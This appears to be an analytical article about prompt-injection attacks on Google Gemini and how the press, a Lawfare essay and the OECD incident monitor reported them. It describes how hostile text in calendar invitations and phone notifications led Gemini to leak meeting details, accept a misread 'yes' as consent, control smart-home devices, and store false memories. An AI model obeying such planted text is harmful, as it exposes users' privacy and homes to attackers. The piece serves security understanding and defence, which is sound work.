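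Some of Schneier's readers disagreed about how fundamental the problem is. One called it a failure to sanitise input, the familiar mistake of letting a database run text typed into a form. Programmers can prevent that mistake because databases have a reliable way to mark text as data, but Schneier says LLMs lack one. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, was more pessimistic than Schneier and doubted that new science could solve the problem within the limits of information theory.

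In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Wen had been only a little more hopeful in 2025, when Engadget quoted him as expecting it to be "with us for a while" and hoping that everyday users would eventually not have to worry about it much.

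An attack can be impractical even when nobody can remove the flaw it exploits. Underhill points out that the outcome depends on how the system handles the planted text and what it has permission to do. Google's user confirmation limits those permissions, so the attacker now also needs the resident to say yes.

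## How was the research used in later reporting on Gemini?

Within a year, journalists could compare two new attacks on Gemini with "Invitation Is All You Need". In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that a calendar invitation could make Gemini leak details of private meetings. In June SafeBreach published new work by Or Yair, who sent hostile text through phone notifications and opened the windows again.

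### A second calendar attack

Miggo put its hostile text in the description of a calendar event. When the user asked about the day's schedule, Gemini summarised the user's meetings, copied the summary into a new event and gave a harmless reply. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that in many companies' set-ups the attacker could then read the new event.

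The parts of Miggo's attack were already known. In 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair had made Gemini add calendar events and had leaked the titles of six meetings. Miggo's attack used only the calendar, so it didn't need a second agent or the delay that their window attack relied on.

Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) noted that SafeBreach had already used a poisoned invitation to control smart-home devices. Neither SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* nor Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) mentioned the earlier work. Android Authority reported Google's fix in its opening summary, SecurityWeek in its last sentence, and Malwarebytes late in its article, where it wrote that the flaw had "reportedly been fixed".

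Malwarebytes advised readers to stop their calendars from adding invitations automatically, which was useful advice that had been scarce in August 2025. SecurityWeek repeated an old mistake by writing that the attack worked "without user interaction" and then explaining that the user had to ask Gemini a question.

Other outlets described the 2025 research poorly or not at all. Çıtak described the SafeBreach work as a way to leak data and left out the attack on smart-home devices in a flat. TechRadar wrote in *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* that prompt injection had so far been "limited to email messages", five months after the press had covered an attack through Google Calendar.

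Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told BleepingComputer that the attack had got past the defences Google added after SafeBreach's report. Android Authority and Çıtak both repeated this. Google responded by adding new defences, which supports Eliyahu's claim, since it would hardly have needed them if the existing ones had stopped the attack.

But in 2025 Google had claimed only that its defences held against the original prompts and many variations on them. Miggo used new text that read like an ordinary request, and it thinks this is why Google's separate model for spotting hostile text missed it. Google's claim could therefore have been true even though the calendar was still open to another attack. None of these articles reports that Miggo tried the original attack or used Gemini to open anyone's window.

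### How Yair got the resident's "yes"

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Yair got past Google's user confirmation. On Android, Gemini's voice assistant can read out notifications from messaging apps. A hostile message could steer the conversation so that Gemini took the user's innocent "yes" as permission for an action the user didn't know they were approving.

According to the post, Yair first tried the delayed instruction that had worked in 2025, and Gemini refused every time. This is evidence from outside Google that the company had blocked the old technique, although it wasn't quite a retest because Yair sent the instruction through a notification instead of an invitation. Yair then used the new technique to regain control of the windows, boiler and lights, and to restore the secret Zoom stream.

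The later attack also weakens two of the doubts about the original one. A stricter calendar setting doesn't help when hostile text can arrive through any app that shows notifications on the phone. The need for a second reply also matters less with a voice assistant, which asks a question and then turns on the microphone for the answer. But the attack worked only on Android, and only if the user had Gemini read notifications. SafeBreach writes that such attacks can work "reliably" but, as in 2025, gives no success rate.

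Yair also got Gemini to attribute a fake message to one of the user's real contacts and to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which is shared between the user's phone and computer. The team had not managed either before. Yair writes that the 2025 technique had failed to make Gemini save anything, which may be why the original paper did not demonstrate its disinformation scenario.

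SafeBreach told Google about the attacks on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that it had mitigated them. A Chinese report, IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), also places the disclosure in August and the fix in mid-November.

Yair's report reached Google eleven days after the Black Hat talk, and about a week after articles in August 2025 said that Google had dealt with the problem. Those articles may well have been right about the original attack, but their readers did not learn until June 2026 that the same team had found a way round the new defences almost at once.

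### Old flaw, new headlines

SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026, more than six months after Google confirmed the fix. The next day, Tom's Guide ran Caswell (2026) under the headline *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp*. The headline and the article's search-engine description ("can leave Android phones vulnerable") both described the flaw in the present tense, and neither mentioned a fix. The headline also overstated the attack, because Yair had hijacked the assistant, not the whole phone.

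TechRadar's headline, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026), was more ambiguous. Most people would probably read "could use" as a warning about a current threat, though it can also describe something that used to be possible. Readers who went on to the summary at the top of the article learned from its third point that Google had patched the flaw in November.

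Several other outlets told their readers sooner:

- SC Media's *Android Gemini prompt injection flaw patched by Google* put the fix in the headline, which none of the eleven outlets compared for August 2025 had done.
- Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, had "now-fixed" in the line under the headline. The "millions" are people an attacker could in theory have targeted.
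- Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reported the fix in the first paragraph and called the work a "direct sequel" to the calendar attacks.
- The Hacker News (2026) opened with what a notification "could have" done and reported the patch in the fourth paragraph.

The Hacker News also wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack. Jungco, who cites The Hacker News elsewhere in the article, attributes that statement to SafeBreach. SafeBreach's post doesn't address the question. Jungco may have asked the company, but it looks as though the article misattributed The Hacker News's statement to the researchers.

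### The invitation as a textbook case

Between the two new attacks, the 2025 research also became an example for policymakers. On 13 February 2026, Bruce Schneier, Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi published an essay version of "The Promptware Kill Chain" in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

Nassi, the invitation paper's first author, is the only one of the essay's writers from the original team, though Feldman is Nassi's doctoral student. Schneier had praised the research as an outsider in September 2025, before co-writing the essay. The essay discusses two cases, the invitation attack and an AI worm that spreads by email. Researchers naturally use the examples they know best, but the essay doesn't mention that Nassi co-wrote the research behind both. It also says that "attackers" got in through a calendar invitation, which might lead a policymaker to think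 a real crime took place.

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an attack, which defenders use to look for places to interrupt it. "Invitation Is All You Need" adapts the idea from conventional computer security and applies it to the calendar invitation.

| Stage | What it means | In the invitation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text gets into what the LLM reads | The title of the invitation |
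| Privilege escalation | The LLM does something its safeguards should prevent | The delayed instruction |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the LLM to reveal what it can reach | Not demonstrated |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one exchange | The invitation stays in the calendar |
| Command and control | The attacker sends fresh orders | Not demonstrated |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or users | Google Assistant launches Zoom |
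| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they came for | Secret video of the user |

The longer paper by Brodt and colleagues counts five of seven stages in the invitation attack, the most for any attack among the 36 studies and incidents it covers from February 2023 to January 2026. The count is a little generous. The paper lists the delay as privilege escalation in this case, but elsewhere it discusses the same trick as a way of avoiding detection during initial access. If the delay belongs under initial access, the invitation attack has four stages. Brodt and colleagues do warn that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp and that attackers can merge them.

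According to the essay, the hostile text persisted in the "long-term memory of the user's workspace". This means only that the invitation stayed in the calendar, where a later question could bring it up again, not that Gemini remembered it. The paper separates these two kinds of persistence and treats the calendar kind as weaker because it depends on the user asking a relevant question.

The framework's advice is to assume that hostile text will get in and to focus on limiting its effects. Miggo's attack supports that assumption, since its text got past a model meant to catch it. Yair's attack complicates the advice on limiting effects. The paper recommends user confirmation for high-impact actions and notes that it can fail through human error, but in Yair's demonstration the user made no obvious error, because the question they thought they were answering was harmless.

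### Incident or hazard?

The OECD monitor labels the 2025 demonstration an "AI Incident", which is wrong by the organisation's own definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events in which an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property.

Nobody lost property or had their privacy invaded against their will, since the only "victim" was a member of the research team. The demonstration showed that harm was possible, which makes it a hazard. The entry also counts harm that was only demonstrated, which the definition doesn't include.

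The error probably comes from how the OECD assigns labels. LLMs read news reports and classify both the event and each article about it. If the articles' labels differ, the OECD uses the most common one. An article describing a window that opens at a stranger's command can easily be mistaken for a report of a break-in.

Other Gemini entries have the same problem. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) says the flaw "could" lead to harm, then calls Yair's work an incident because the flaw "was exploited in demonstrations". OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) also calls another set of flaws an incident, while acknowledging that nobody had reported any theft.

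The clearest example is OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), about a flaw in Google's business version of Gemini. The entry lists eleven articles on the same discovery. The LLM classified nine as reporting an incident and two as reporting a hazard, on the grounds that those two described no actual harm. The entry counts as an incident because most of its articles were classified that way. Counts of how often AI has hurt people are therefore likely to include some laboratory demonstrations if they rely on the monitor.

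### From windows to data

Later coverage still mentioned the physical effects but no longer led with them. In January this was mostly because Miggo's attack leaked meeting information and had no physical effects to report. The June coverage is a better test of what journalists chose to emphasize, since Yair's work had both physical and non-physical effects and SafeBreach's summary listed smart-home devices first.

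Later reports varied in how prominently they featured the smart home. The Hacker News mentioned connected windows in its first sentence, and the subheading of Paganini (2026), in *Fake Context Alignment*, ended with control of smart-home devices. Expert Insights, which writes for security staff, did not mention the home until near the end. The headlines on TechRadar and Tom's Guide were about losing control of Gemini or the phone.

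Some outlets reported data theft that SafeBreach had not described. eWeek's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* said that Gemini "quietly exfiltrates your data" and that this was "exactly" what the researchers had demonstrated. SC Media gave the example of an attacker extracting the user's contacts. SafeBreach's post describes locating the user and streaming video, which are serious invasions of privacy, but it does not demonstrate the theft of contacts, messages or files.

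The kill-chain essay and paper treat the original research similarly. The essay mentions smart-home devices only briefly and ends its worked example with the Zoom stream. The paper names data theft as the most common goal among its 36 cases and lists a physical effect only for the invitation attack.
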